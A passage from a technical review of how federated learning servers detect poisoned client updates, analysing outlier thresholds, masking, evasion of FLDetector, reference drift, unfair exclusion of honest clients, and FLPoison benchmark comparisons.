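| 12 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 3.19 | 0 |

FedNIA removes only clients whose error is strictly above the threshold. With ten attackers, the threshold equals their error, so FedNIA keeps them. With 12, the threshold is higher than any client's error, so it removes no one. A larger error would not make the attackers easier to catch, because if all 12 had an error of 300, the threshold would rise to about 328.

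To see why, let the attackers' error exceed the honest one by $g$, and let δ be the attacker share. The mean is then $\delta g$ above the honest error, and the standard deviation is $g\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}$. The attackers are above the threshold only if

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}} > \lambda$$

The gap $g$ cancels out, so a better autoencoder that doubled it would change nothing.

### A ceiling on exclusions

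A similar limit holds whatever the errors are. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the clients is above the threshold. Their errors exceed the mean by more than $\lambda\sigma$, so the other clients must on average be more than $p\lambda\sigma/(1-p)$ below it. Deviations of that size give a variance greater than $\lambda^2\sigma^2 p/(1-p)$. The variance is $\sigma^2$ by definition, so

$$p < \frac{1}{1+\lambda^2}$$

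This applies Cantelli's inequality, a standard bound on how much of a distribution can be far above its mean, to the errors of one round. Hallaji and colleagues cite the inequality to justify the form of their threshold. The ceiling on exclusions follows mathematically from their rule and is not one of their findings.

The table shows the ceiling for a round of 50 clients and the average number of honest clients the rule excludes if nobody attacks and the errors are normally distributed.

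| λ | Share of clients it can exclude | Most clients out of 50 | Honest clients excluded with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 100% | 49 | 25 |
| 1 | under 50% | 24 | 8 |
| 2 | under 20% | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | under 10% | 4 | 0.07 |

Reconstruction errors cannot be negative and often have a long upper tail, which makes false exclusions more common. If they followed an exponential distribution, λ = 2 would exclude 5 percent of honest clients, or 2.5 out of 50 on average.

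With λ = 2, the rule can catch up to nine attackers out of 50. FedNIA's main tests went up to ten, the smallest number at which the rule must miss at least one attacker in every round, however well the autoencoder works. Accuracy stayed fairly stable with ten attackers, which suggests that the remaining poisoned updates did little harm. But Hallaji and colleagues assume only that attackers are a minority, and λ = 2 cannot exclude all of them once they make up 20 percent of the round.

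Hallaji and colleagues also compared λ = 1, 2 and 3. Raising λ from 1 to 2 considerably reduced false alarms, but raising it to 3 substantially increased missed attackers, so they chose 2 as the best balance. The ceiling on exclusions partly explains this result, because with λ = 3 the rule can exclude at most four of 50 clients. If ten were malicious, it would miss at least six. The best λ therefore depends on the share of attackers, and a value that works well up to 20 percent may be useless at 25 percent.

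Random sampling makes this worse. If 20 percent of a large population is malicious, a round of 50 clients has ten or more attackers 56 percent of the time. If 10 percent is malicious, the figure is 2.5 percent, or about 12 rounds in 500. According to Ben Ghali and colleagues, a single malicious update that gets through can ruin the global model in an untargeted attack.

An operator could choose a smaller λ. The earlier calculation gave 17 as a safe bound on the number of attackers in a round of 50, and catching 17 requires λ below 1.39. With normally distributed errors and no attack, a λ near 1.39 would exclude about four honest clients each round.

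### Masking

One attacker's very large error can also hide other attackers. Suppose 44 honest clients have an error of 1, five attackers have an error of 3 and a sixth has an error of 100. The mean is 3.18 and the standard deviation is 13.8, so the threshold with λ = 2 is about 31. The rule removes the sixth attacker but keeps the other five, which it would have removed if the sixth had been absent. Using the mean alone as the threshold does not help, because 3.18 is also above 3.

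Statisticians call this masking. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) gives an example with ten measurements, eight between 2.1 and 2.6 and two at 8.2 and 8.3. The two outliers are only 1.87 and 1.91 standard deviations above the mean. In a sample of ten, no value can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, so a cut-off of 3 would never exclude a client from a round of ten.

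One remedy is to repeat the rule after each removal. Without the client at 100, the threshold falls to 2.41 and the rule excludes the five attackers at 3. Repetition doesn't help against 12 attackers at 3, because the first pass removes nobody. If nobody attacks and the errors are normally distributed, repeating the rule with λ = 2 until it removes nobody else also raises the share of honest clients excluded in a large round from 2.3 to about 4 percent.

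Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, score each client by the cosine similarity between its model and the average model. They first set the cut-off at two standard deviations from the median score, instead of the mean. They then repeat the rule, raising the multiple by 0.5 after each pass to limit wrongful exclusions.

That change matters more than it seems. In the example with 12 attackers at 3, the median is 1, so the threshold is 2.71 instead of 3.19 and all 12 are above it. With two groups of identical errors, the median plus λ standard deviations catches the attackers if

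$$\delta(1-\delta) < \frac{1}{\lambda^2}$$

For λ = 2, this holds for every attacker share below one half. Experiments by Muñoz-González and colleagues are consistent with the calculation. They made 30 percent of clients malicious or faulty, more than a threshold at the mean plus two standard deviations could exclude, and their method detected all of them on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a spam dataset.

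The median does not prevent masking on the first pass, though, because one extreme error still inflates the standard deviation. Raising the multiple for the second pass can then set the threshold too high to catch the remaining attackers. If 12 attackers each have an error of 3 and another has an error of 100, the first pass removes only the last. The second pass uses a multiple of 2.5, which gives a threshold of about 3.15, so the other 12 stay. A multiple of 2 would have given a threshold of 2.72 and removed them.

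### The median absolute deviation

The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures spread, and a few extreme values cannot inflate it. It is the median of the errors' distances from their median. For errors of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 3, the median is 1.0, the distances are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 2, and the MAD is 0.1. Changing the 3 to 300 leaves the MAD at 0.1.

For normally distributed data, the MAD times 1.4826 is about equal to the standard deviation. Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend a cut-off of 3.5 such units from the median. Applied to high errors only, this gives

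$$\tau = \text{median} + 3.5 \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}$$

In their ten measurements, the two outliers are about 26 units from the median, so the rule easily catches both.

*TinyGuard* (2026) sets the threshold at the median plus a multiple of the unscaled MAD, while *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) multiplies the MAD by 1.4826 first. Three unscaled MADs are about two standard deviations, so a threshold set there would exclude roughly one honest client in 50, compared with one in 700 for three scaled MADs.

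If more than half of the errors are identical, the MAD is zero, and any client even slightly above the median would have an infinite anomaly score. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* uses the ordinary standard deviation in that case, but this allows masking again. In the example with one attacker at 100, the five attackers at 3 would be only 0.14 standard deviations above the median.

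### Comparing the cut-offs

In practice, honest clients' errors vary, so the next table repeats the examples with those errors normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Each round has 50 clients. The figures are approximate calculations, not experimental results.

| Cut-off | Caught: 5 at 3 | Caught: 12 at 3 | Caught: 5 at 3, one at 100 | Honest clients excluded if nobody attacks |
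|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 12 | 1 of 6 | 25 |
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 5 | 0 | 1 of 6 | 1 |
| Median + 2 standard deviations | 5 | 12 | 1 of 6 | 1 |
| Median + 3.5 scaled MADs | 5 | 12 | 6 of 6 | under 0.1 |
| Always two clusters | 5 | 12 | 1 of 6 | 25 |
| First gap wider than 30% of the range | 5 | 12 | 1 of 6 | under 1 |
| Ten highest errors | 5 | 10 | 6 of 6 | 10 |
| Fixed at 1.35 | 5 | 12 | 6 of 6 | under 0.1 |

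The MAD rule does best among the cut-offs that use only the current round. With 12 attackers, its threshold is about 1.6, far below the attackers' error of 3. With 23 attackers, the threshold is about 2.6, which is still below 3.

However, the MAD rule assumes that honest errors form a single group. If 12 honest clients with rare data had errors of 3, it would exclude all 12. A threshold of the mean plus two standard deviations would keep them, because the ceiling that stops it from excluding a large group of attackers also applies to honest clients.

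Small rounds also make the MAD less reliable. In simulations with clean normal data, Iglewicz and Hoaglin found that keeping the chance of at least one false alarm at 5 percent required a cut-off of 3.60 for samples of 40 and 4.19 for samples of ten. An operator with ten hospitals should therefore use a higher multiple than one with 50 phones per round.

### Clusters and gaps

A clustering rule divides clients into two groups and excludes the one with higher errors. It does not require the number of attackers in advance, and attackers can even be a majority if the score remains reliable. But an algorithm that must produce two clusters will discard about half the clients when all of them are honest. It also tends to put a single extreme error in its own cluster, leaving the other attackers with the honest clients.

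FLDetector scores clients by their history and checks for clusters before excluding any. According to *FedSECA* (2024), it averages each client's suspicion scores over a window of rounds and uses the gap statistic to estimate how many groups the clients form. It divides the clients in two and keeps the lower-scoring group only if the estimate is more than one. This check prevents most needless exclusions, but it cannot distinguish a group of attackers from a group of honest clients with unusual data.

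FL-CLEANER sorts the clients by error and starts with the lowest. It accepts each subsequent client if the gap between its error and the previous client's is no more than a set fraction of the difference between the round's highest and lowest errors. Ben Ghali and colleagues set this fraction at 0.3. At the first larger gap, the server excludes all remaining clients. Without an attack, there is usually no gap that large, so the rule keeps almost every honest client.

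The gap rule has two weaknesses. A single error of 100 widens the range so much that the rule accepts a step of almost 30, which lets the attackers at 3 through. Starting from the lowest error can do more damage. If one client has an error of 0.1 and the others are between 0.8 and 1.2, the largest acceptable step is 0.33 but the first step is 0.7, so the rule keeps only the client at 0.1. Starting from the median client and accepting every client below it would avoid this. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* similarly never excludes a client at or below the median.

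### Removing a fixed number

Removing the ten clients with the highest errors is immune to masking, because only the order of the errors matters. But the rule removes ten clients whether or not anyone attacks. With five attackers it also removes five honest clients, and with 12 it leaves two attackers in. Muñoz-González and colleagues likewise object that Zeno, which ranks clients and keeps a preset number, wastes good updates when few or no clients are bad. An operator who set the number to remove at the safe bound of 17 would lose a third of the updates in every round without an attack.

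A statistical test can use an upper bound on the number of outliers without always removing that many clients. NIST's *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test* describes a generalised version that removes the most extreme value after comparing it with a critical value, recomputes the mean and standard deviation, and repeats this up to the bound. The number of outliers is the number of the last step at which the extreme value exceeds the critical one, even if it did not at earlier steps.

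In NIST's example with 54 measurements, the first two steps are not significant at the 5 percent level, but the third is, so the test identifies three outliers. A procedure that stopped at the first nonsignificant result would have identified none.

This test solves the problem of 12 attackers at 3. On the first step, an attacker is only 1.75 standard deviations from the mean, below the critical value of 3.13. By the twelfth step, the one remaining attacker is 5.8 standard deviations away, above the critical value of about 3.0, so the test reports all 12. With a bound of 17 and no attackers, it would exclude any clients in only about 5 percent of rounds.

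The test assumes normally distributed errors, and NIST warns that it may otherwise detect non-normality rather than outliers. The test also checks for unusually low errors, but a server would normally keep updates with low errors. Taking the logarithm of the errors first may help if the distribution has a long upper tail.

### Thresholds from earlier rounds

A threshold set from clean rounds does not change when attackers join. In the table, a threshold of 1.35 is 3.5 standard deviations above the honest average. It catches every attacker in all three cases, and would do so even if most clients in the round were malicious. But it depends on honest clients' errors staying the same. If later training raised them from about 1 to about 1.5, the same threshold would exclude more than 90 percent of honest clients.

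*Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* combines both approaches. In each round, the server expresses a client's score as the number of scaled MADs above the median, which adjusts for changes during training. The operator chooses what share of honest clients to exclude and uses earlier runs with only honest clients to set a fixed cut-off. This is better than assuming a normal distribution, but the earlier runs must be known to be clean and their clients must resemble the real ones.

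*FedLNS* instead keeps a bank of past clients' signatures, which summarise certain layers of their models. It measures how far each current client deviates from the bank's median, using the MAD, and divides the clients into two groups by their deviation. A bank that holds several rounds is less likely than a single round to have a malicious majority, so one unlucky round has less effect on the reference. The bank must still contain mostly honest signatures, so attackers who hold a majority from the first round would corrupt it.

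### What to do with a flagged client

The mildest response, used by FedNIA, is to drop the update for the current round and judge the client afresh in the next. An honest client with a 2.3 percent chance of exclusion loses about one round in 43, which hardly matters. If the server removed a client only after flagging it in at least two of three rounds, as the heat-map methods of Zheng and colleagues do, it would remove an honest client by chance only 0.16 percent of the time. But an attacker could then poison one round in three without being removed.

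Down-weighting keeps part of a suspicious update. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) reduces a flagged client's weight for several rounds, so an attacker doesn't regain full influence by behaving well once. But an attacker can offset the lower weight by sending a larger update. In the earlier example with five clients, giving the attacker's update of −9 a tenth of the normal weight brings the average to 0.76, close to the honest 1.0. If the attacker sends −90 instead, the average is −1.2. Down-weighting should therefore be combined with a limit on the length of updates.

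Permanent exclusion needs evidence from many rounds. Muñoz-González and colleagues count each client's good and bad rounds and start every client with three imaginary rounds of each kind. A client with $a$ good and $b$ bad rounds has an estimated reliability of

$$\frac{3+a}{6+a+b}$$

The server multiplies the client's weight by this number whenever the client's update passes the current round's test. It permanently blocks the client once the probability that the client's true reliability is below one half exceeds 0.95. The paper gives five bad rounds as the minimum for a block, but by its formula, five in a row give a probability of only 0.945, and a sixth raises it to 0.967.

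After five rounds, the method usually blocked clients that sent random noise. On CIFAR-10, it blocked only 20 percent of the clients with noisy images in a group of ten clients and 2.7 percent in a group of 100, but these clients did not noticeably harm the model. Blocking also saves bandwidth because the server stops sending the model to blocked clients.

Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that settings that block attackers sooner also block honest clients more easily. The risk to honest clients depends on the cut-off used in each round. If a detector uses the mean as its cut-off and flags honest clients at random half of the time, each has a 1.6 percent chance of being flagged in all of the first six rounds, and its cumulative risk of being blocked grows as training continues. With a false exclusion rate of 2.3 percent per round, chance alone would almost never block anyone.

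The server may repeatedly misjudge an honest client with unusual data, because that client's error may be high in every round. The server would then block the client as quickly as an attacker, and the model would permanently lose anything it could learn only from that client. Muñoz-González and colleagues divided the data equally and at random in their experiments, so they did not test this case.

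Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend strict rules for discarding data and looser ones for deciding what to investigate. A consortium of hospitals can follow that advice by excluding a suspicious update from the round, asking the hospital that sent it about its data and software, and banning the hospital only if the answer points to an attack. In a phone network, few clients return and the operator cannot question users individually, so it has little reason to do more than exclude the update from the round.

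## How detectors miss attackers and exclude honest clients

A threshold can separate attackers from honest clients only if their scores differ. The scores may be similar because attackers can deliberately keep theirs low, undetected poisoned updates can change what the detector learns as normal, and honest clients with unusual data can score as high as attackers.

### Attackers who know the score

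A detector reduces an update with thousands or millions of parameters to a single score, so many different updates get the same one. An attacker who knows how the server computes the score can search for harmful updates that score low. This weakness is best documented for FLDetector, the history-based detector mentioned earlier.

FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its last one. For client $k$ in round $t$, the prediction is

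$$\hat{g}_t^k = g_{t-1}^k + H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

where $g_{t-1}^k$ is the client's previous update, $w_t - w_{t-1}$ is the latest change in the global model, and $H_t$ estimates how updates change as the model moves. The suspicion score is the distance between the prediction and the update the client actually sends. Suppose a client last sent 1.0, the global model has since moved by −0.1, and $H_t$ is 2. The server expects 0.8. An honest client that sends 0.7 is off by 0.1, while a client that sends −0.8 is off by 1.6.

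This score measures whether a client behaves consistently, not whether its updates help the model. The server also uses the same $H_t$ for every client, so its predictions are probably less accurate for clients with unusual data.

Khan and colleagues first made the tasks slightly harder by perturbing the images or the labels. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, FLDetector still caught every attacker and excluded no honest client. On FEMNIST, where each client is a real writer, it excluded nobody and so missed every attacker. They explain that honest updates on the two easier datasets lie close together, so a malicious one stands out, while FEMNIST updates are far enough apart that a malicious one can go unnoticed.

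They then adapted an attack to FLDetector, so that malicious updates stayed close to what the server predicted. They tested it on four datasets with two training algorithms and four attacker shares, 32 combinations in all. FLDetector missed at least some attackers in 30 of them. (The text of the paper mentions only one exception, but the results list two, both on CIFAR-10.) These are the results with 20 percent of clients malicious:

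| Dataset | Honest clients excluded, FedSGD | Attackers missed, FedSGD | Honest clients excluded, FedAvg | Attackers missed, FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62% | 30% | 6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 33% | 17% | 67% |
| FEMNIST | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

On MNIST with FedSGD, FLDetector removed 36 of the 80 honest clients and none of the 20 attackers. This raised the attackers' share of clients from 20 to 31 percent, so the model would have been safer without the detector. On Fashion-MNIST with FedSGD, FLDetector caught 70 percent of the attackers but also removed so many honest clients that the attackers' share fell only to about 16 percent.

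In general, if a detector misses a fraction $m$ of attackers and excludes a fraction $e$ of honest clients, the attacker share changes from $\delta$ to $\delta'$, where

$$\frac{\delta'}{1-\delta'} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \cdot \frac{m}{1-e}$$

The attacker share falls only if $m + e$ is less than 1. By this measure, FLDetector reduced the share in ten of the 32 combinations, left it unchanged in nine and increased it in 13.

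These figures don't measure how much damage the undetected attackers did. Khan and colleagues measured how detection errors affect FedRecover, which relies on a detector to identify the attackers before it repairs the model. On FEMNIST, accuracy was 82 percent without an attack and 66 percent after one. When the detector missed 30 percent of attackers and excluded 30 percent of honest clients, the repaired model reached only 67 percent. With both error rates at 50 percent, the repaired model was less than 66 percent accurate for every client.

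An operator cannot recognize this kind of failure from the server's log. On FEMNIST the log would show no exclusions, just like a run without attackers. On MNIST with FedSGD it would show dozens, as if the detector were working well. The operator can learn more by rehearsing an attack, which needs no test data. The server copies the updates from a past round, replaces a few with malicious ones designed with knowledge of the detector, and counts how many the detector catches. A rehearsal covers only the attacks the operator thinks of, so it is still worth limiting the length of every accepted update.

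### Does random noise keep attackers guessing?

Hallaji and colleagues also tested FedNIA against adaptive attackers, and FedNIA's accuracy stayed fairly stable as the number of attackers grew. But these attackers knew only their own local models, not the server's defence, so they could adapt to the training process but not to the activation score. The question from the FLDetector experiment therefore remains open after this test. Hallaji and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced adaptive attackers may challenge FedNIA, and they leave such attackers to future work.

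In FedCLEAN, Ben Ghali and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence in full, following a security principle called Shannon's maxim, but they don't test such an attacker. Their four attacks add noise to the update, reverse it, enlarge it or replace it with a constant, and none of them uses knowledge of the defence.

Hallaji and colleagues argue that the randomness of FedNIA's noise inputs can make it harder for attackers to optimise their updates. They cite research on a different kind of randomness, in which the server picks its aggregation function at random so that an attacker doesn't know which calculation to prepare for. FedNIA always uses the same calculation and changes only the noise.

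The noise also makes little difference to the score. The autoencoder's errors on new and old noise inputs are similar, which helps reliability but also makes the score easier to predict. The average output of the earlier neuron, which outputs 1.20 on noise, typically varies by about 0.18 from one draw of 100 inputs to the next. But the server runs every model in a round on the same inputs, so all clients share much of this variation.

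Fresh noise prevents an attacker from preparing a model for 100 particular inputs, but a model that behaves normally on Gaussian noise in general can still evade detection, and the blind spot described earlier leaves plenty of room for such models. The attacker cannot know the threshold exactly, because it depends on the other clients' errors, but a score well below the usual range would pass anyway. Secretly varying which layers the server examines, or the kind of noise it uses, would probably make the attacker less certain of passing, although no experiment cited here has tested this.

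### A reference that drifts

Because FedNIA learns what is normal from the current global model, poison that gets into the model makes similar poison harder to detect later.

Hallaji and colleagues give three reasons why this should not escalate. FedNIA removes anomalous updates before they can affect the global model. If some get through, the honest majority limits their effect. And the server fixes the reference before the round's updates arrive, so attackers cannot use those updates to change the reference they are judged against.

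The last point is correct, but it protects the reference for only one round. The first point assumes that the detector works, which is in doubt. This assumption is weakest at the start of training, when the autoencoder has learned little. The argument about the majority depends on whether honest clients' training undoes the poison.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let $r_t$ be how far poison has moved some activation from its clean value. Attackers make up a share $\delta$ of clients and can exceed the reference by a margin $\tau$ without being excluded. Honest clients' training undoes a fraction $\rho$ of the drift in each round. After averaging,

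$$r_{t+1} = (1-\delta)(1-\rho)\,r_t + \delta\,(r_t + \tau)$$

The drift stops growing at $\delta\tau / ((1-\delta)\rho)$. The table uses 10 percent attackers and a margin of 1, and compares this with a reference that never changes.

| Drift that honest training undoes per round | Reference follows the global model | Reference stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 0.69 |
| None | grows by 0.1 per round without limit | 1 at most |

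As Hallaji and colleagues argue, the honest majority limits the poison's effect if honest data counteract it strongly. Backdoors are harder to limit because honest clients have no images with the trigger, so their updates may undo very little of the poison. In that case, the drift reaches 10 after 100 rounds, even though no single update exceeds the reference by more than 1.

Drift in the reference can also make the detector exclude the clients best able to correct it. In the 5 percent case, the reference ends up 2.2 from the clean value. An honest client whose data would undo 60 percent of that drift differs from the reference by 1.3, which is more than the permitted margin, so the server excludes it.

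In FedNIA's experiments, accuracy stayed fairly stable over 500 rounds even when the threshold unavoidably let some attackers through. This is somewhat reassuring, but those attackers did not know about the detector, so they could not deliberately exploit the drift.

An autoencoder that has learned a poisoned model reproduces its activations as well as it would a clean model's, so its error doesn't reveal the poisoning. The operator can get a better check by saving the autoencoder periodically and scoring the current global model with the old versions. The error will also rise during normal training, so the operator needs a clean run for comparison. Saved copies of the global model also let the operator restore an earlier version if something looks wrong.

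Training the autoencoder on an older global model slows the drift but does not stop it. If honest training reverses none of the drift, a delay of $k$ rounds reduces the drift per round from $\delta\tau$ to $\delta\tau/(1+\delta k)$. With 10 percent attackers, a ten-round delay halves the drift per round.

A fixed reference stops the drift, but it has to be trustworthy from the start. FedCLEAN relies on its 250 labelled images for this. SafeFL, the method of Dou and colleagues, creates its synthetic dataset once, after the first 25 or 30 of 1,000 to 2,000 rounds, and does not change it afterwards. This protects the dataset from later poison, but poison in those first rounds can affect every decision that follows.

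### Honest clients with unusual data

Honest clients can also get high scores. In the FedCLEAN experiments, Ben Ghali and colleagues measured how many honest clients each defence excluded when there were no attackers. They tested two ways of dividing the data. In one, each client had only two classes, and in the other, each client had a mix drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1.

| Defence | MNIST, two classes | Fashion-MNIST, two classes | MNIST, Dirichlet | Fashion-MNIST, Dirichlet |
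|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedGuard | 82.0% | 95.9% | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| FedCAM | 48.0% | 47.5% | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| FedCVAE | 46.8% | 45.6% | 42.8% | 44.3% |
| FLEDGE | 4.2% | 3.4% | 0.04% | 2.6% |
| FedCLEAN | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.04% | 0.1% |

FedCAM excludes clients whose error is above the mean, so it would exclude about half of them even if their data were alike. Because unusual data raise a client's error, the same clients may be excluded repeatedly, whereas random exclusions would still let every client take part in about half of its rounds.

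These exclusions do not always show in overall accuracy. When MNIST was split so that each client held two digits, accuracy with FedCAM was within a percentage point of accuracy without a defence, but with FedGuard it fell to 61.4 percent. FedGuard keeps only models that do well on generated examples, and an honest model trained on two digits probably does badly on the other eight.

Dou and colleagues ran a similar test on five image datasets. With no attackers present, FLAME excluded 35 to 44 percent of clients, FLDetector 32 to 48 percent, DeepSight at most 8 percent and the clustering version of SafeFL at most 2 percent. These figures need some caution because another version of SafeFL is designed to treat half of the clients as suspicious in every round, yet the same results show it keeping at least 92 percent of honest ones.

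FLDetector also does more harm than SafeFL when it wrongly flags an honest client, because it removes flagged clients for good and restarts training without them. SafeFL ignores them only for the current round, which Dou and colleagues chose partly to avoid losing honest clients permanently.

### When honest updates are meant to be large

Some systems give more weight to clients for whom the model performs poorly. In one such scheme, each client multiplies its update by its loss, so a loss of 3 triples the update's size. The server receives only the scaled update and cannot tell from its size whether the client has a high loss or is enlarging its update to do harm.

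To address this, the server in *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 labelled examples of each class to work out the direction in which that class pulls the model. It then checks whether each update is a mixture of these directions with no negative amounts, as an honest update should be. Suppose two classes pull in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). An update of (0, 3) is large but could come from an honest client with a high loss on the second class. No mixture with non-negative amounts can produce an update of (−1, −1), even though it is smaller.

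Across four datasets and seven attacks, FUSE rejected between 0 and 9.7 percent of the honest high-loss updates it was meant to protect. This is a good result, but the method needs trusted data. It also rejects the maximum of four clients in every round, so it would exclude four honest clients from a round in which all ten were honest. The theory assumes that each class looks the same at every client, which may not hold for hospitals with different scanners.

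### The harm that averages hide

If a rare class makes up 2 percent of the test images and the model's accuracy on it falls from 90 percent to zero, overall accuracy drops by only 1.8 points. Random variation between runs can easily be that large.

Khan and colleagues demonstrated the problem with the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, after removing 90 percent of the images from every class but one. Without an attack, overall accuracy was 68 percent, but the average over the ten classes was 52 percent. The attack reduced these figures to 48 and 27 percent. With balanced classes, the same attack reduced overall accuracy to 43 percent, so the unbalanced model looked more robust even though it did worse on most classes. Of the 50 defence papers they surveyed, only 4 percent evaluated clients individually.

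*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested aggregation rules, not detectors, on medical data divided among the institutions that collected them. Most of the rules reduced the influence of whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. In the heart disease data, this was the Swiss hospital, the smallest of four, with 30 patients in the training data. The median gave it about half the influence it would have had if all four hospitals had counted equally. For images of skin lesions, the median instead reduced the influence of the largest of six centres, which held 53 percent of the data.

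The damage can also be concentrated at one client. In the heart disease experiments, an attack that kept its values within the normal spread of honest updates did the least damage on average. But with median aggregation, it reduced accuracy at the worst-served hospital by 9.5 points, while with unweighted averaging that hospital's accuracy hardly changed.

A detector that excludes the same hospital in every round goes further than these rules by removing all of that hospital's influence. Malkani also found that, with a trimmed mean weighted by the amount of data, leaving out the Hungarian hospital lowered accuracy by an average of 19 points at the other three hospitals and by 34 points at the Hungarian hospital itself.

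*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that wrongly flagged participants may also suffer reputational damage, lose payments and miss future work. It says developers should consider whether excluding a legitimate client would do more harm than missing an attacker.

The share of flagged clients that are attackers depends on how common attackers are. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 2.3 percent of honest clients. If 20 percent of clients are malicious, 91 percent of flagged clients are attackers. If only 1 percent are malicious, that figure falls to 29 percent. At 0.1 percent, the highest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical in large systems, it is 4 percent, so 24 out of 25 flagged clients are honest.

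### Finding and protecting unusual clients

Where the same clients return often, the operator should count flags per client as well as per round. At a random false exclusion rate of 2.3 percent, an honest client that takes part in 100 rounds should receive two or three flags and has less than a 0.3 percent chance of receiving eight or more. Chance therefore doesn't explain 40 flags, but the operator cannot tell from the count alone whether the client is an attacker or an honest client with rare data.

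Malkani recommends monitoring performance at each hospital separately. Each client can test the global model on its own data and report the accuracy for each class. If accuracy falls mainly at the clients that the server keeps excluding, the detector may be discarding updates the model needs. A malicious client could fake such a report, so it justifies an investigation but not automatic readmission.

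The server can also keep flagged clients but limit their influence, either by down-weighting them or by clipping updates. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* tested down-weighting only on MNIST. If the server clips every update to a length $M$ and averages 50 clients equally, admitting one attacker in place of an honest client moves the result by at most $M/25$. That risk may be acceptable if it keeps a hospital with rare patients. Ten coordinated attackers could move the result by $0.4M$ in every round, so clipping is suitable only when the operator has good reason to expect few attackers.

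## Comparing the defences on the same attacks

Most of the results so far come from separate experiments, each with its own datasets, attacks and share of attackers. A detector that caught every attacker in one paper may have been tested against an easier attack than the trimmed mean was in another. A few studies have tested many defences in the same experiments, so their results are easier to compare.

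### FLPoison: 17 defences against 15 attacks

Zhang and colleagues built the FLPoison benchmark for their survey *SoK*. It tests 17 defences against 15 attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data among clients, for a total of 2,040 combinations. In FedSGD, clients send a single gradient per round. In FedOpt, they train locally for longer, and the benchmark's settings make it equivalent to FedAvg with equal weights. The clients' data are either similarly distributed or follow a Dirichlet split with α = 0.5, and every client takes part in every round.

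Eight of the attacks alter the update and are mostly meant to lower accuracy. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent, averaged over those eight attacks and the two algorithms. It includes FLTrust for comparison, although that defence uses trusted data.

| Defence | MNIST, similar clients | MNIST, different clients | CIFAR-10, similar clients | CIFAR-10, different clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
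| Plain average | 73 | 52 | 60 | 54 |
| Median | 89 | 56 | 72 | 66 |
| Trimmed mean | 74 | 44 | 63 | 60 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 74 | 45 | 67 | 67 |
| Krum | 71 | 46 | 70 | 51 |
| DeepSight | 81 | 52 | 68 | – |
| FLAME | 90 | 63 | 75 | 60 |
| DnC | 96 | 70 | 76 | 64 |
| FLTrust | 94 | 90 | 74 | 70 |

In every column, the median was the best of the four simple rules or within a point of the best. With different clients on MNIST, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum did worse than the plain average. FLTrust was far ahead there, but its root data came from the same distribution as the clients' data.

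Of the defences that need no trusted data, DnC had the highest overall average on both datasets. It takes a random subset of the parameters, finds the direction in which the updates vary most, and drops the clients furthest out in that direction. This requires less computation than related filters that examine updates in every direction at once.

The other seven attacks poison the data, and most of them plant backdoors. Their average success rates, again in percent, put the defences in a very different order:

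| Defence | MNIST, similar clients | MNIST, different clients | CIFAR-10, similar clients | CIFAR-10, different clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 84 | 69 | 57 | 59 |
| Median | 40 | 45 | 52 | 57 |
| Trimmed mean | 79 | 60 | 67 | 57 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 71 | 55 | 55 | 48 |
| Krum | 16 | 42 | 8 | 10 |
| DeepSight | 25 | 47 | – | – |
| FLAME | 9 | 35 | 17 | 19 |
| DnC | 49 | 58 | 13 | 22 |
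| FLTrust | 21 | 17 | 47 | 46 |

Krum stopped most backdoors on CIFAR-10 but reduced the model's accuracy. With different clients, accuracy under these attacks was only 50 percent, compared with 75 percent for the geometric median. Multi-Krum did better with FedOpt, reaching 72 percent accuracy with an attack success rate of 8 percent. On MNIST with different clients, however, attacks on this combination succeeded 55 percent of the time.

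These averages include some attacks that barely worked. Across all defences on CIFAR-10, a standard backdoor attack called BadNets succeeded 74 percent of the time, while one that alternates between planting the backdoor and hiding it succeeded only 5 percent. ALIE lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.2 to 70.1 percent, although Baruch and colleagues had used it to do severe damage on the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues explain that the formula for ALIE's strength gave values that were too small, so the attack needs tuning by hand. The results for untuned ALIE are therefore weak evidence of how well a defence works.

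Some of DeepSight's CIFAR-10 runs failed with errors, leaving gaps in the tables. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to settings that did not adapt. In one run that finished, with FedSGD and different clients, DeepSight's average accuracy was 24 percent. The benchmark kept each defence's original settings as far as possible, which may be unfair to DeepSight, but an operator with no test set would also struggle to find better ones.

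DeepSight was also the slowest defence, taking 1.7 million times as long as plain averaging on a small MNIST model. The median, the geometric median, Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan took 15 to 53 times as long as averaging. If averaging takes a tenth of a millisecond, those five rules take at most about 5 milliseconds and DeepSight takes almost three minutes.

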